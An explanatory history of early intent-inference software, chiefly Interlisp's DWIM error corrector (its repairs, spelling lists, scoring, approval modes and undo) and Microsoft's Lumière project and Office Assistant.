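# Early user-intent inference systems, from Interlisp's DWIM to Microsoft's Office Assistant

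## What it means for software to infer intent

Intent inference is a program's attempt to work out what a user wants from input or behaviour that does not fully state it. Spelling correction is the most familiar kind. Interlisp, a programming system that researchers used from the early 1970s, has an error corrector called DWIM (for "Do What I Mean"). The Interlisp-D Reference Manual's *DWIM* chapter shows a session in which a programmer typed PRETTYPRNT instead of PRETTYPRINT, the command that prints a program in a neat indented layout. DWIM searched a list of functions that the programmer often used, found PRETTYPRINT, displayed the change and ran the command. A system without such a corrector would have stopped with an error message, and the programmer would have had to find the slip and retype the line.

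Between the late 1960s and the 2000s, programmers extended the idea well beyond correcting spelling. Some wrote help programs that tried to recognise the task behind a series of commands. The Lumière project at Microsoft Research estimated how likely a spreadsheet user was to want help, and with what. Microsoft then shipped a derivative, the Office Assistant, in Office 97. It was an animated character, by default a paperclip, which the public came to know as Clippy and mostly disliked.

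DWIM worked on programs written in Lisp. A Lisp programmer writes the name of a function first and then the things it applies to, all inside parentheses. Russell and Sheil (1983), in *Introduction*, give the example (PLUS 1 2), which means 1 + 2. When one expression sits inside another, the result of the inner one passes to the outer one. Interlisp reads whatever the user types, evaluates it, prints the result and waits for more. If the user types (SETQ FOO (IPLUS 1 2)), IPLUS adds the two whole numbers, SETQ stores the sum under the name FOO, and the system prints 3.

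Suppose the user types IPLUSS instead of IPLUS when adding 1 and 2. Without DWIM, Interlisp reports an "undefined function" error because no function has that name, and it suspends the computation in a state called a break, where the user can inspect the problem and fix it by hand. With DWIM switched on, Interlisp prints =IPLUS to report the correction, then prints the result, 3, and the session continues.

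### Repairing, guessing and deciding

A program that infers intent may have to repair failed input, guess the user's unstated goal, and decide whether to act on that guess. A program that does one of these well may do another badly.

A system that repairs errors has the most evidence to work from. The error shows that something is wrong and usually which word is at fault, and the right answer is nearly always a name the system already holds. Warren Teitelman, a programmer at the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), wrote DWIM. In his 1972 paper *Automated programmering*, he remarked that a system can correct a surprisingly large percentage of errors without any knowledge of what the program is for. Repair can still go wrong. *Medley Forgiveness*, in the beginner's primer Medley for the Novice, gives the example of a programmer who misuses a function named MY-FUNCTION. If the system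 does not recognise the name, DWIM may read the hyphen as a minus sign and rewrite the expression to subtract FUNCTION from MY.

Guessing a goal usually starts without any error. Someone opens a menu in a spreadsheet, closes it, opens two more and then stops moving the mouse. Each action is legal, and many different goals could explain them. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first published in 1998) treated a search through several menus and a sudden pause as evidence that a user would welcome help. It also allowed for users who pause because something unrelated to the task has distracted them. The candidates now include everything a person might do with a spreadsheet, as well as just looking around, rather than a short list of names.

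Once a program has a good guess about what the user wants, it can act at once, ask first, make an offer and wait, or stay silent. Horvitz and colleagues described the choice as a balance between the benefits and drawbacks of acting, and the drawbacks vary a great deal with the situation. After an error, the user's work has already stopped, so a bad correction usually adds little trouble. Interrupting someone halfway through a sentence is more disruptive, and can be a nuisance even when the guess is accurate.

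### Goals and needs

Software can correctly infer what a user is doing and still misjudge what would help. Horvitz and colleagues defined *goals* as the tasks or subtasks at the focus of a user's attention, and *needs* as information or automated actions that would reduce the time or effort of achieving those goals.

The standard example comes from the Office Assistant. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office 97, describes it in Hardcore Software's _Clippy, The F*cking Clown_. When a user opened a new document in the word processor Word, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return, the Assistant displayed a message that the user seemed to be writing a letter. This was a reasonable guess about the user's goal, but clicking "Yes" opened what Sinofsky calls an incredibly complicated wizard (a series of boxes to fill in), with many letter options that mostly went unused. Someone who has just typed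 "Dear Anna" already has a way of writing letters, and may need no help or only something small, such as a way to line up the address.

Needs also differ between people with the same goal. In Lumière's model, a user's needs depended on their current goal and their competence with the software, which in turn depended on their experience and any help they had already received. If two people want to print a wide table across the long side of the page, the one who does not know the word "landscape" needs to be told which option to choose, while the one who prints such tables every week needs to be left alone.

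### Bayes' rule

Guessing and deciding both turn on how sure the program should be. The designers of Lumière used probabilities for this, and the mathematics underneath is Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 1 in 10 is the same as odds of 1 to 9 in favour. Then:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

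The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = (P(H) / P(not H)) × (P(E | H) / P(E | not H))

Suppose, for example, that one user in ten would welcome help, so the initial odds are 1:9. Suppose also that 60% of users who would welcome help search through several menus, but only 10% of other users do. The likelihood ratio is then 60/10, or 6. When the program detects such a search, it multiplies the odds by 6, giving 6:9, or a probability of 6/15 (40%). If the user then pauses, and a pause is twice as likely in someone who would welcome help, the odds double to 12:9 and the probability rises to about 57%.

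The second multiplication is valid only if users who search menus are no more likely to pause than users who don't, both among those who want help and among those who do not, and that may be false. Horvitz and colleagues noted that a hard task might also make a user more prone to distraction, which causes pauses too. They represented such dependencies in diagrams called Bayesian networks so that the calculation could account for them.

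The probability that a user wants help depends as much on the starting odds as on the evidence. For an expert who would welcome help only one time in a hundred, the same search and the same pause give odds of 12 to 99, or about 11%. A program with no information about its user has to treat experts and beginners alike, so it will interrupt experts too often or help beginners too rarely. The decision to interrupt also depends on how much a wrong interruption hurts the user compared with how much a right one helps, so the 57% figure is not enough to decide it.

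The same arithmetic explains why repair is the easier job. People sometimes type PRETTYPRNT when they mean PRETTYPRINT, but hardly ever when they mean another command. The likelihood ratio is so large that almost any starting odds lead to the same answer. DWIM scored how closely two words matched rather than computing probabilities, but it had this kind of strong evidence to work with.

### Who built such systems, and why

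Teitelman came to the subject as a graduate student at MIT. His doctoral thesis under Marvin Minsky, *PILOT* (Teitelman, 1966), argued that artificial intelligence programs were so complex that their programmers could not predict what they would do, and that most of the work went into running, changing and rerunning them. PILOT, a Lisp system, made the changes easier by letting users attach "advice" to a function, meaning extra steps to carry out before or after it, without knowing how the function worked. Users typed this advice in something close to English, and a set of rules turned it into Lisp, so that "X IS LESS THAN Y" became (LESSP X Y).

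PILOT did little guessing. If its rules failed to turn a request into a Lisp computation, it printed "I DONT UNDERSTAND" and the offending text. The phrase "do what I mean" appears in a footnote about notation in the thesis. PILOT's pattern rules used a double dash that could stand for several things depending on the context, and Teitelman explained it as "a DWIM statement". This footnote may be why some people date the error corrector to 1966, including the writer of a post on the Unix Heritage Society mailing list (TUHS, 2024). The same post dates CORC, an earlier programming language with automatic correction, to 1962. If that is right, Teitelman was not the first to have a computer correct programmers' mistakes.

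The thesis anticipated DWIM. In its closing chapter, Teitelman discussed a request to increment X and print Y, which PILOT's rules misread by treating "X and print Y" as a single unit. Teitelman argued that an input that does not translate into a recognisable computation is a sign that some rule has been applied where it should not have been, and that the system should undo some of its steps before reporting an error. DWIM likewise treats a failure as evidence about what the user meant. Between the thesis and DWIM, *Toward a Programming Laboratory* (Teitelman, 1969) described a version of PILOT inside BBN's Lisp that corrected errors according to instructions the user had given it beforehand.

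DWIM grew out of Teitelman's irritation with errors that a computer could have corrected. *History of Interlisp*, his 2008 memoir, describes a FORTRAN compiler reporting in 1960 that the word DIMENSION was misspelled on line 70. Teitelman thought that if the compiler could recognize the misspelled word, it should have accepted it and continued. Then one night at BBN, the keys of a teletype kept sticking and doubling letters. Teitelman thought any competent Lisp programmer looking on would have understood the typing without knowing what the program was meant to do. He believed the computer should correct such errors because people's time was worth more than the computer's. The memoir also calls DWIM the best-known feature of BBN's Lisp and "in some cases, reviled".

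Teitelman's memoir dates DWIM to 1970. *Background and Acknowledgements*, the opening pages of the 1983 Interlisp manual edited by Michael Sannella, gives 1968 and names the machine as an SDS 940, which BBN replaced soon afterwards. The earlier date is more credible, because Teitelman was writing almost forty years after the event and his memoir gets another date wrong. It has work on the first Interlisp manual beginning in 1975, but the title page of his *Interlisp Reference Manual* (1974) carries a revision date of October 1974.

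DWIM had no representation of what a programmer was trying to achieve. In 1972 Teitelman named this as the next problem to attack, hoping that users could then be less specific and the system could take more initiative. During the 1980s other researchers wrote help systems designed to infer the plan behind a user's questions or commands. In 1988 some of the people who later built Lumière published a probabilistic model of an airline pilot's goals, intended to help choose what information the cockpit should display.

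Microsoft's reasons in the 1990s were commercial. Menus and the mouse had made each command easier to reach, but Sinofsky writes in Hardcore Software that the number of commands grew faster than people could learn them. The company added manuals, tutorials, wizards and a tip of the day, until users needed an overview of the help itself. Customers asked for features that Office already had. In most workplaces, people relied on a colleague who had mastered the software, and Sinofsky's team set out to build the abilities of this "guru" into the product. A guru could understand questions in the asker's own words, such as Sinofsky's example "how do I hide the elephants in Word", where the elephants are the ¶ signs that mark the ends of paragraphs.

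### Timeline

- **1966.** Teitelman submits the PILOT thesis in June. BBN gets its first Lisp, on a small PDP-1 computer.
- **1967.** BBN brings out a compatible Lisp for the SDS 940.
- **1968.** Teitelman adds DWIM to the SDS 940 system, according to the 1983 manual's history.
- **1970.** BBN-Lisp, an enlarged successor, runs on the PDP-10.
- **1972.** BBN-Lisp becomes Interlisp, a joint effort of BBN and the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center. In December Teitelman's *Automated programmering* appears at the Fall Joint Computer Conference.
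- **1988.** Cooper, Horvitz and two colleagues publish their model of pilots' goals.
- **1993.** The Lumière project begins. Its first prototype is ready late in the year, as Horvitz, in *Lumiere Project*, the project's web page, records.
- **January 1994.** The researchers demonstrate a prototype for the spreadsheet Excel to Microsoft's Office division.
- **1995.** Microsoft ships the Answer Wizard, which interprets typed questions, in Office 95.
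- **January 1997.** The Office Assistant ships in Office 97.

The end of the Assistant is harder to date. Sinofsky writes that Microsoft improved it in the next release and retired it by the one after that, while Horvitz lists it as part of Office 2003. Both accounts can be true if "retired" means that Microsoft stopped showing the character unless a user asked for it. The usual dates are 2001, when Office XP came with the Assistant switched off, and 2007, when Microsoft released a version of Office without it, but neither Sinofsky nor Horvitz gives a year for either change.

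## How Interlisp's DWIM corrected errors

Interlisp called DWIM only when a program used a variable with no value, which Lisp programmers call an unbound atom, or tried to run a function with no definition. *Automatic Error Correction*, the DWIM chapter of a 1970s Interlisp manual, lists no other triggers. An attempt to add a number to a list stopped the program just as it would have with DWIM off.

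In both cases the system has met a name it does not recognise, and DWIM began as a way of fixing such names. In a footnote to the 1977 paper *A Display Oriented Programmers Assistant*, Teitelman recalled starting work in 1969 with a "primitive spelling corrector" for a certain class of mistakes. The manual's history gives the date as 1968, and Teitelman's memoir gives it as 1970. By the time of the manual, spelling correction was the last in a longer list of repairs.

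### From the error to the resumed computation

Suppose a program contains the expression (ITIMS N M), but the programmer meant ITIMES, the function that multiplies whole numbers. The interpreter, the part of Interlisp that runs programs, treats the first item in the parentheses as a function name. When it finds no function called ITIMS, it calls the function FAULTEVAL. Teitelman explains in the memoir that FAULTEVAL originally only reported the error, but that users could redefine it. Switching DWIM on replaced it with a version that tried to repair the error first.

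DWIM tries its repairs in a fixed order until one applies. For ITIMS, that repair is spelling correction, which finds ITIMES. DWIM evaluates the corrected expression at the point where the error occurred and returns the result to the interpreter, which uses it as if the original expression had produced it. The program keeps everything it had computed before the error.

DWIM also changes ITIMS to ITIMES in the program itself, so the error doesn't recur when the same line runs again. Lisp makes this easy because it stores programs as lists, which programs can modify, and has a standard function, RPLACA, that replaces the first item of a list. DWIM can't make this permanent correction when a program builds an expression as it runs and then evaluates it, because the misspelling is in whatever built the expression. It can still correct the name, but has to do so every time.

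If no repair applies, or the user turns one down, FAULTEVAL reports the error as it would have done without DWIM.

### The order of repairs

For an unbound name, DWIM tried the following repairs in this order:

1. **Quote marks.** Lisp normally replaces a name with its value, and QUOTE tells it to use the name itself. If the name begins with a quote mark, as in 'FOO, DWIM changes it to (QUOTE FOO). It prints no message, since the user typed the mark on purpose.
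2. **CLISP.** This extension of Interlisp let people write arithmetic in the ordinary "infix" order, with the operator between the numbers. DWIM turns N-1 into (SUB1 N), Lisp's way of subtracting one from N.
3. **An 8 in the name.** On the terminals of the time, the left parenthesis was above the 8, so DWIM treats the 8 as a parenthesis typed without the shift key.
4. **A 9 in the name.** DWIM treats it as a right parenthesis.
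5. **A 7 at the start of the name.** DWIM treats it as a quote mark.
6. **Edit commands.** If the user has just typed the name at the terminal and it is a command belonging to Interlisp's program editor, DWIM opens the editor and carries out the command there.
7. **The user's own repairs.** Users could write a function to handle notations of their own, and DWIM runs it at this point.
8. **Local variables.** If the name occurs inside a function, DWIM looks for a similar name among that function's variables. If the user typed it while a function was suspended in a break, DWIM searches the variables of the suspended function.
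9. **The general spelling list.** DWIM looks for a similar name among variables that the user has recently worked with.

The order matters because more than one repair can fit the same name. Suppose a function has a variable called COUNT, and the programmer types COUNT9 when aiming for COUNT followed by a right parenthesis. Spelling correction would change COUNT9 to COUNT, and the parenthesis would still be missing. DWIM avoids this by looking for 8s and 9s first. The drawback is that a programmer who mistypes the name ITEM9 as ITM9 will first see DWIM propose a parenthesis. Similarly, because DWIM tries CLISP early, it can turn a hyphenated name such as MY-FUNCTION into a subtraction.

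DWIM's parenthesis repairs also restructure the expression around the error. In one of the manual's examples, (SETQ X (LIST (CONS 8CAR Y) (CDR Z)) Y), the user typed an 8 instead of the parenthesis before CAR. The parenthesis after the first Y, meant to close the CAR expression, therefore closes the CONS expression, and the ones meant to close the CONS and LIST expressions close LIST and SETQ. DWIM moves everything back to its intended level, giving (SETQ X (LIST (CONS (CAR Y) (CDR Z)) Y)). It assumes that the user did not notice the slip and kept typing as though the parenthesis were there, and the repair works only if that is true. Teitelman called such errors particularly nasty to fix by hand, because the programmer had to rearrange the whole expression as well as remove the digit.

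The edit-command repair involves a bigger guess. Suppose a user defines a function called FOO and then types P, the editor's print command, without entering the editor or saying what to print. DWIM assumes the user wants to edit the last thing they referred to, so it displays =FOO, enters the editor and prints the function there. The user has spelled everything correctly but left out two steps, which DWIM fills in. The later Interlisp-D Reference Manual drops this repair and moves the parentheses to the 9 and 0 keys, as on modern keyboards.

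DWIM had a separate, longer list for undefined functions. Some entries covered cases where the user had made no typing mistake. If the system had set a function's definition aside, DWIM restored it, and if the definition was in a file, DWIM offered to load it. Another entry handled missing spaces. If a function with a variable X contained (MEMBERX Y), and MEMBER was a known function, DWIM changed the expression to (MEMBER X Y). Spelling correction again came last.

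Interlisp's error-correction mechanism also handled CLISP, a notation that users wrote deliberately. Teitelman explained in a 1973 paper that Interlisp checked an expression for CLISP only after the expression had caused an error, and then converted it to ordinary Lisp. Users could therefore mix the two notations without marking which was which.

### Spelling lists

DWIM looked for the correct spelling of a word in short lists, four of which it maintained purely for spelling correction. Searching every name in the system would have made correction "intolerably slow", according to *Automatic Error Correction*. Comparing two words took about a hundredth of a second, so a system with 2,000 names would have needed some 20 seconds to correct one typing mistake.

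| List | What DWIM used it for | What added words to it | Temporary words kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPELLINGS1 | Undefined functions typed with the name before the parenthesis, as in FACT(3) | Running a function typed that way | 30 |
| SPELLINGS2 | Other undefined functions | Running, defining, loading, editing or printing a function | 30 |
| SPELLINGS3 | Unbound variables | Evaluating, setting or editing a variable, or loading a file that sets it | 30 |
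| USERWORDS | Names given to commands such as PRETTYPRINT and the editor | Defining, loading, editing or printing functions, and the same uses of variables as for SPELLINGS3 | 60 |

The lists for functions started with common system functions, such as CONS and COND, while USERWORDS started empty. DWIM added all other entries based on what the user did. If a user ran CALLS(EDITF), for example, DWIM put CALLS on SPELLINGS1 and could correct CALLLS(EDITV) later in the session. If the user typed the misspelled version first, the correction failed because CALLS was not yet on the list.

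Each spelling list had a permanent section and a temporary one. Most new words went to the front of the temporary section, and words already there moved back to the front when the user used them again. When the section grew past its limit of 30 or 60 words, DWIM dropped the last word, which had gone unused the longest. System functions and other functions that the user ran directly from the terminal went into the permanent section.

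A word also became permanent once DWIM chose it as a correction, even if the user rejected the correction. DWIM moved the word to the front of the whole list, on the grounds that a word someone has misspelled once is worth remembering.

The search stopped as soon as it found a word with no disagreements, so moving words to the front saved time. Matching the first word took about 0.02 seconds, while going through a list of 60 took half a second. If two words both matched perfectly, DWIM took whichever came first, usually one it had proposed before. The order of the list thus partly served the same purpose as the starting odds in Bayes' rule, though only for perfect matches.

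DWIM chose a list according to where the error occurred, so the same letters could mean different things in different places. For example, LAMBDA is the word that introduces a function's list of variables. To avoid typing it, a user could add L to the short list for that position. DWIM would then interpret L as LAMBDA there, but L could still be a variable name everywhere else.

### Measuring closeness

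DWIM scored each candidate by its relative agreement with the word the user had typed:

relative agreement = 1 − (number of disagreements ÷ length of the longer word)

The system expressed the result as a whole number from 0 to 100, which avoided decimal arithmetic. The usual cutoff was 70.

| Typed | Candidate | Disagreements | Longer word | Relative agreement | Reaches 70? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
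| CONX | CONS | 1 | 4 letters | 75 | Yes |
| CS | CONS | 2 | 4 letters | 50 | No |
| PRTTYPRNT | PRETTYPRINT | 2 | 11 letters | 82 | Yes |
| CONZ | CONS | 1 | 4 letters | 75 | Yes, but tied |
| CONZ | COND | 1 | 4 letters | 75 | Yes, but tied |

CS and PRTTYPRNT are both missing two letters. DWIM accepted PRTTYPRNT because its nine remaining letters left little doubt about the intended word, while CS could be short for many things. With a cutoff of 70, one wrong letter was acceptable in a word of four letters (a score of 75) but not in a word of three (67), and two wrong letters required a word of at least seven. However long the words were, DWIM abandoned a comparison once more than two letters in either word had no match in the other.

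DWIM made no correction when two words tied for the best score, even if that score was above the cutoff. For example, CONZ and CONX are each one letter away from both CONS, which builds lists, and COND, which chooses between alternatives, so DWIM would correct neither if both words were on its list. VONS would not tie the two, because it differs from CONS by one letter and from COND by two.

DWIM skipped candidates whose length alone ruled them out. With a cutoff of 70, a match for a word of n letters could have at most n ÷ 0.7 letters, rounded down. The limit was seven letters for a five-letter word and two for a two-letter word, so DWIM would have rejected CONS as a correction for CS without comparing any letters.

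To count disagreements, DWIM compared the two words from left to right and discarded letters that agreed. When two letters disagreed, it set one aside in case it matched a later letter in the other word. If the user typed CNOS for CONS, the Cs matched, but the N in CNOS did not match the O in CONS, so DWIM set the N aside. The Os then matched. When DWIM reached the N in CONS, it paired that letter with the N set aside earlier and recorded a transposition. DWIM treated matching letters up to two places apart as transposed, and counted any further apart as a disagreement.

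DWIM did not count a transposition as an error if the word had no other errors, so NAD and AND had a relative agreement of 100, and DWIM could correct even very short words. If there were other errors, the transposition counted too. IPULX differs from IPLUS by one transposition and one wrong letter, so it scored 60, too low for a correction. Users who typed quickly could change a setting so that transpositions never counted, which raised the score to 80. The manual's reasoning was that fast typists transpose letters much more often than slower typists, who are unlikely to make a transposition and another mistake in the same word.

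DWIM also didn't penalize doubled letters, so CONNSSS matched CONS perfectly. The manual attributes this stuttering to "teletype diseases", and a teletype with sticking keys had given Teitelman the idea for DWIM. DWIM subtracted the extra letters from the length of the typed word before calculating the score. Otherwise, it would have accepted a long enough row of Xs as PP, the short form of PRETTYPRINT, because two disagreements matter little in a long word.

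DWIM also allowed for shift-key mistakes. It treated two characters as matching if they shared a key, as 1 and ! did, or if the user had typed the lower-case form of a capital letter. Because keyboards differed, Interlisp had a setting for the Model 33 teletype, which had @ and P on the same key.

DWIM's spelling rules account for common errors by typists and machines. DWIM gave NAD a score of 100 against AND because people often swap adjacent letters when they type. A simple letter-by-letter comparison would have given it 33, since two of its three letters are in the wrong place.

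### The factorial session

The manual's main example combines most of these repairs. A user wants a function, FACT, that computes factorials: the factorial of 3 is 3 × 2 × 1, or 6. The user types this definition:

```
(FACT (LAMBDA (N) (COND
    ((ZEROP N9 1) ((T (ITIMS N (FACCT 8SUB1 N]
```

COND takes a series of clauses, each containing a test and a result, and returns the result from the first clause whose test succeeds. ZEROP tests whether a number is zero. T always counts as true, so a clause that begins with T means "otherwise". The square bracket closes all open parentheses. The user meant to define the factorial of 0 as 1, and the factorial of any other number N as N times the factorial of N − 1.

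Interlisp accepts the definition because it does not check names until it runs the function. The user then asks to see the definition, but types PRETTYPRNT for PRETTYPRINT and FACCT for FACT. DWIM corrects the command. The misspelled function name does not trigger DWIM, because asking PRETTYPRINT to print a function that does not exist is not an error in Interlisp. PRETTYPRINT would normally have printed a message saying that it could not print FACCT, but its programmers had it call the spelling corrector directly, so it prints the definition of FACT.

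The user then runs FACT(3), and DWIM makes five repairs:

1. **N9 becomes N and a right parenthesis.** ZEROP needs the value of N9, which has none. Restoring the parenthesis closes the test after N and makes 1 the result. It also releases the "otherwise" clause, which the missing parenthesis had trapped inside the first clause.
2. **The "otherwise" clause loses its extra parentheses.** Because of them, Lisp tries to run T as a function. DWIM checks for three common ways of misplacing a T clause, and this is one of them.
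3. **ITIMS becomes ITIMES.** One letter is missing from a word of six, for a relative agreement of 83.
4. **FACCT becomes FACT.** The only difference is a doubled letter, so the agreement is 100.
5. **8SUB1 becomes a left parenthesis and SUB1.** The expression is now (SUB1 N), which subtracts one from N.

Interlisp prints 6, the correct answer. The function now looks like this:

```
(FACT [LAMBDA (N)
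    (COND
      ((ZEROP N) 1)
      (T (ITIMES N (FACT (SUB1 N])
```

To find the factorial of 3, FACT calls itself for 2, 1 and 0. DWIM makes each repair only once because it has corrected the stored definition by the time FACT calls itself.

DWIM repaired only code that the program reached. If the user had started with FACT(0), DWIM would have fixed N9, the test for zero would have succeeded, and Interlisp would have printed 1. The other four mistakes would have stayed in the program until someone tried a larger number. Interlisp's DWIMIFY command could correct a whole function without running it. Teitelman found it especially useful for preparing functions that had never been run for the compiler, which translates programs into a faster form.

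### Correcting a program without knowing its purpose

None of the five repairs depends on knowing what a factorial is. They fit Teitelman's claim that many errors can be corrected without such knowledge. The manual describes these as errors another Lisp programmer could fix, but neither it nor the 1972 paper gives their share of all errors. The factorial session shows that such corrections are possible, but not how often they arise, because its mistakes were chosen deliberately.

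The imagined programmer doesn't know the program's purpose but knows, among other things, the rules of Lisp, the layout of the keyboard and the names in use. DWIM needed some version of this knowledge, part of which the manual and the 1972 paper call "context". In the paper's examples, DWIM corrects DEFIN to DEFINE, a common system function. It can also correct FATC to FACT when the user has just defined FACT, because it has added that name to a spelling list. When NN appears inside FACT, DWIM changes it to N because N is the name of that function's argument. In Teitelman's account, context consisted of the names that people had used recently and the place in the code where the error occurred.

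According to the manual, DWIM gave users who wrote their own repairs access to the faulty name or expression, the expression around it, the function it was in and that function's full definition. They could also check whether the error was in something just typed or in a stored program.

DWIM's spelling corrector used only a small part of what a Lisp programmer knows. Suppose the user types (CONZ X Y). A Lisp programmer would see at once that this should be CONS, because CONS takes two items like X and Y, while COND takes clauses in parentheses. DWIM compares only the letters, finds that CONS and COND match equally well, and makes no correction. It therefore fell short even of a programmer who knew Lisp but not the program's purpose.

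Other mistakes can be corrected only by someone who knows what the program is meant to do. Suppose the user had written ADD1 instead of SUB1 in the definition of FACT, which was meant to compute factorials. To compute the factorial of 3, the function would have first tried to compute the factorial of 4, then 5, and so on without end. Both names are correctly spelled Lisp functions, so nothing would have triggered DWIM.

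Teitelman recognised this limit, so he planned to work next on representing a user's intent. The 1972 paper presents the existing system as only the first in a series of "progressively more intelligent" helpers.

In *The Interlisp Programming Environment* (1981), Teitelman and Larry Masinter, a colleague at Xerox, wrote that DWIM stood for a philosophy that ran through the whole system, although most users thought of it as a single package. Interlisp should "make reasonable interpretations when given unrecognized input" and fill in details that the user left out. They wanted users to feel that they were conversing with an agent that interpreted requests in context and did not stop them to demand a correction or information when the answer was obvious.

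Much of Interlisp worked this way. The commands for loading files, saving them and setting breaks all ran the spelling corrector when they were given an unfamiliar name. A user who had just defined a function could open it in the editor by typing EDITF(), because Interlisp filled in the last name the user had referred to. *Medley Interlisp Features Demos*, a more recent introduction to the system, likewise describes DWIM as "more an attitude" than a spelling corrector.

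The philosophy depends on telling when something is obvious. For misspellings, DWIM had a workable test that used a cutoff of 70 and a rule against ties. For a missing name, it relied only on the assumption that people usually mean the last thing they mentioned. The 1981 account describes a more demanding task for the system than the 1972 paper's examples do, but the task is still interpretation from context. The later Interlisp-D Reference Manual has the same spelling lists, formula and cutoff.

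## Approval, undo and the cost of a wrong correction

Interlisp's users could choose how much DWIM corrected without their approval. In TRUSTING mode, DWIM made most corrections immediately and reported each one. In CAUTIOUS mode, it asked before changing any of the user's functions. According to *Automatic Error Correction*, Interlisp came with DWIM set to CAUTIOUS mode.

The mode made almost no difference to commands typed for immediate execution, because DWIM nearly always corrected these without requesting approval. When a user typed (SETQ FOO (NCOCN FIE FUM)), DWIM printed =NCONC and ran the command. Teitelman wrote in 1972 that DWIM was more careful when a correction involved a program. This was probably because a typed command runs once, in front of the person who typed it, while a change to a stored function affects every later run. DWIM's messages for corrections to typed commands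 began with an equals sign, while those for changes to a function had an arrow, as in ITIMS [IN FACT] -> ITIMES, to draw the user's attention to the altered program.

Even in TRUSTING mode, DWIM needed approval for some repairs to stored functions. It always asked before turning an 8 or a 9 into a parenthesis, a repair that could rearrange a whole expression. It also asked before splitting a run-on word, such as BREAKFOO, into two. The factorial session ran in TRUSTING mode, so DWIM asked about N9 and 8SUB1 but corrected ITIMS and FACCT on its own.

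The manual also shows the session in CAUTIOUS mode, where DWIM asks about all five repairs. The user approves the first two. When the user doesn't reply to the questions about ITIMS and FACCT, DWIM pauses, prints three dots and YES, and makes both corrections. The user answers NO to the last question, and the program stops in a break at 8SUB1.

### Silence as consent

A user could respond to DWIM in six ways. Y accepted the correction and N refused it. Control-E had the same effect as N for ordinary errors, and ^ refused the correction without letting the error cause a break. Pressing the space bar or carriage return made DWIM wait indefinitely, giving the user time to think. If the user did nothing for a set number of seconds, DWIM gave the default answer, which was yes unless the manual stated otherwise.

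DWIM waited three times longer than usual for an answer about a parenthesis. For run-on words, the default answer changed to no if the first part had fewer than three letters or was shorter than the second part. Many long names begin with a short word, so a short first part is weak evidence that the user left out a space.

Users often typed their next command before the computer had finished the last one, and DWIM could have mistaken that typing for an answer to its question. It therefore rang the terminal's bell several times, set aside anything already typed, and restored it afterward.

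Long computations could finish unattended because DWIM treated silence as consent. In the 2008 memoir, Teitelman recalled users starting a computation, going for coffee, and returning to find it complete, with several corrections made along the way. He wrote that DWIM defaulted to yes or no depending on how close the match was, but according to the 1972 paper and the manual, silence counted as yes for ordinary misspellings. These two sources are better evidence because they date from when people were using the system. Teitelman may have been remembering the rule for run-on words.

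The rule works only if a user who objects is there to say so. DWIM could not distinguish a user who had stepped away from one who agreed.

### What undo could reverse

Users could undo every correction DWIM made. Interlisp kept a history of each session and stored what it needed to reverse each command's effects. For example, before changing part of a list or the value of a variable, it saved the old contents or value.

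Users could undo one command without undoing the ones after it. In an example from the 1972 paper, someone removes the property MORPH from every item on the list ELTS, then realises that the list should have been ELEMENTS. Typing UNDO restores the lost information, and USE ELEMENTS FOR ELTS repeats the command on the right list. If the user notices the mistake only after doing other work, that work survives. Users could also undo an UNDO, which let them switch between two versions of their data.

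Interlisp's undo protected programs less completely than typed commands. Each basic operation that changed something came in two versions, one that saved the old information and one that didn't. Interlisp automatically used the saving version for anything typed at the terminal. In a program, the programmer chose which version to use, because saving could slow down an operation that ran thousands of times. For debugging, a setting called TESTMODE made programs use the saving versions throughout.

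When DWIM corrects a program that is already running, UNDO can always remove the correction itself, but it can reverse what the program did afterwards only if the program was using the saving versions. The 1972 paper describes undo for lists and variables in the computer's memory. That mechanism would not recall a sent message or a printed page.

### The no-harm argument

The manual claims that "even when DWIM is wrong, no harm is done". DWIM acts only after an error, when the user would have had to step in anyway, so a correct guess saves work. A wrong guess adds almost no work, because the user only has to interrupt the program and undo the change before making the correction that would have been necessary without DWIM.

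The argument that approval and undo limit the harm of a wrong correction is mostly convincing for typed commands. The user sees the correction appear and can stop it, and Interlisp has saved the information needed to reverse it. The argument is weaker when the user doesn't notice the mistake.

Suppose a function has an argument called TOTAL1, and its programmer refers to TOTAL2 but forgets to define it. Five of the six characters match, giving a relative agreement of 83, well above DWIM's cutoff of 70. In TRUSTING mode, DWIM would replace TOTAL2 with TOTAL1, print a line about it, and let the program finish with a wrong but perhaps plausible answer. Without DWIM, the program would have stopped at the undefined name, with its state intact for the programmer to inspect. A programmer who misses DWIM's message has to notice the wrong result and trace its cause, as well as add the missing definition.

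Medley for the Novice says that unwanted corrections can create work for the user. When DWIM mistakes a hyphenated name for a subtraction, it also changes the function, and the user has to fix it. The primer calls this "as much a blessing as a curse", because the change points out the misused expression.

DWIM took precautions against running code twice. One of its repairs dealt with an "otherwise" clause that the programmer had accidentally put inside the clause before it. By the time Lisp reached the misplaced clause and reported an error, it had already evaluated the expression before that clause and discarded the result. DWIM needed the result to continue, so it had to evaluate the expression again, which would repeat any side effects, such as printing a line or adding an item to a list. DWIM therefore asked "OK TO REEVALUATE" first, unless the expression used only functions listed as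 safe.

DWIM's check for whether an expression was safe to evaluate twice could fail, because it covered only the names of the functions and not what they did in that expression. The list of safe functions included SETQ and IPLUS, so by the manual's rule (SETQ X (IPLUS X 1)) would pass, even though evaluating it twice adds 2 to X instead of 1.

The manual gives one exception to the no-harm claim in a footnote. A mistaken correction might start a destructive computation, and the user might lose information before interrupting it. According to the footnote, no such incident had yet occurred. The later Interlisp-D Reference Manual moves the exception into the main text and still reports no incident.

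### The "delete *$" story

Programmers nevertheless told a story about this kind of accident. It appears in the Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang, which gives no date, source or victim's name, so it is best treated as folklore.

In one story, Teitelman had added a DWIM feature to the command interpreter at Xerox PARC. The editor there named backup files by adding a dollar sign to the original name. A programmer who wanted to free some disk space typed "delete *$", where the asterisk stood for any name, to delete all the backups, but there were none. DWIM reported that it had not found *$, interpreted the command as "delete *", and began deleting every file on the disk. The programmer stopped it after losing about half a dozen files.

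Interlisp's documented spelling rule would not have made this correction. The strings `*$` and `*` differ by one character, and the longer one has two characters, so their relative agreement is 50, below the usual cutoff of 70. If the story is true, the command interpreter must have used some other rule.

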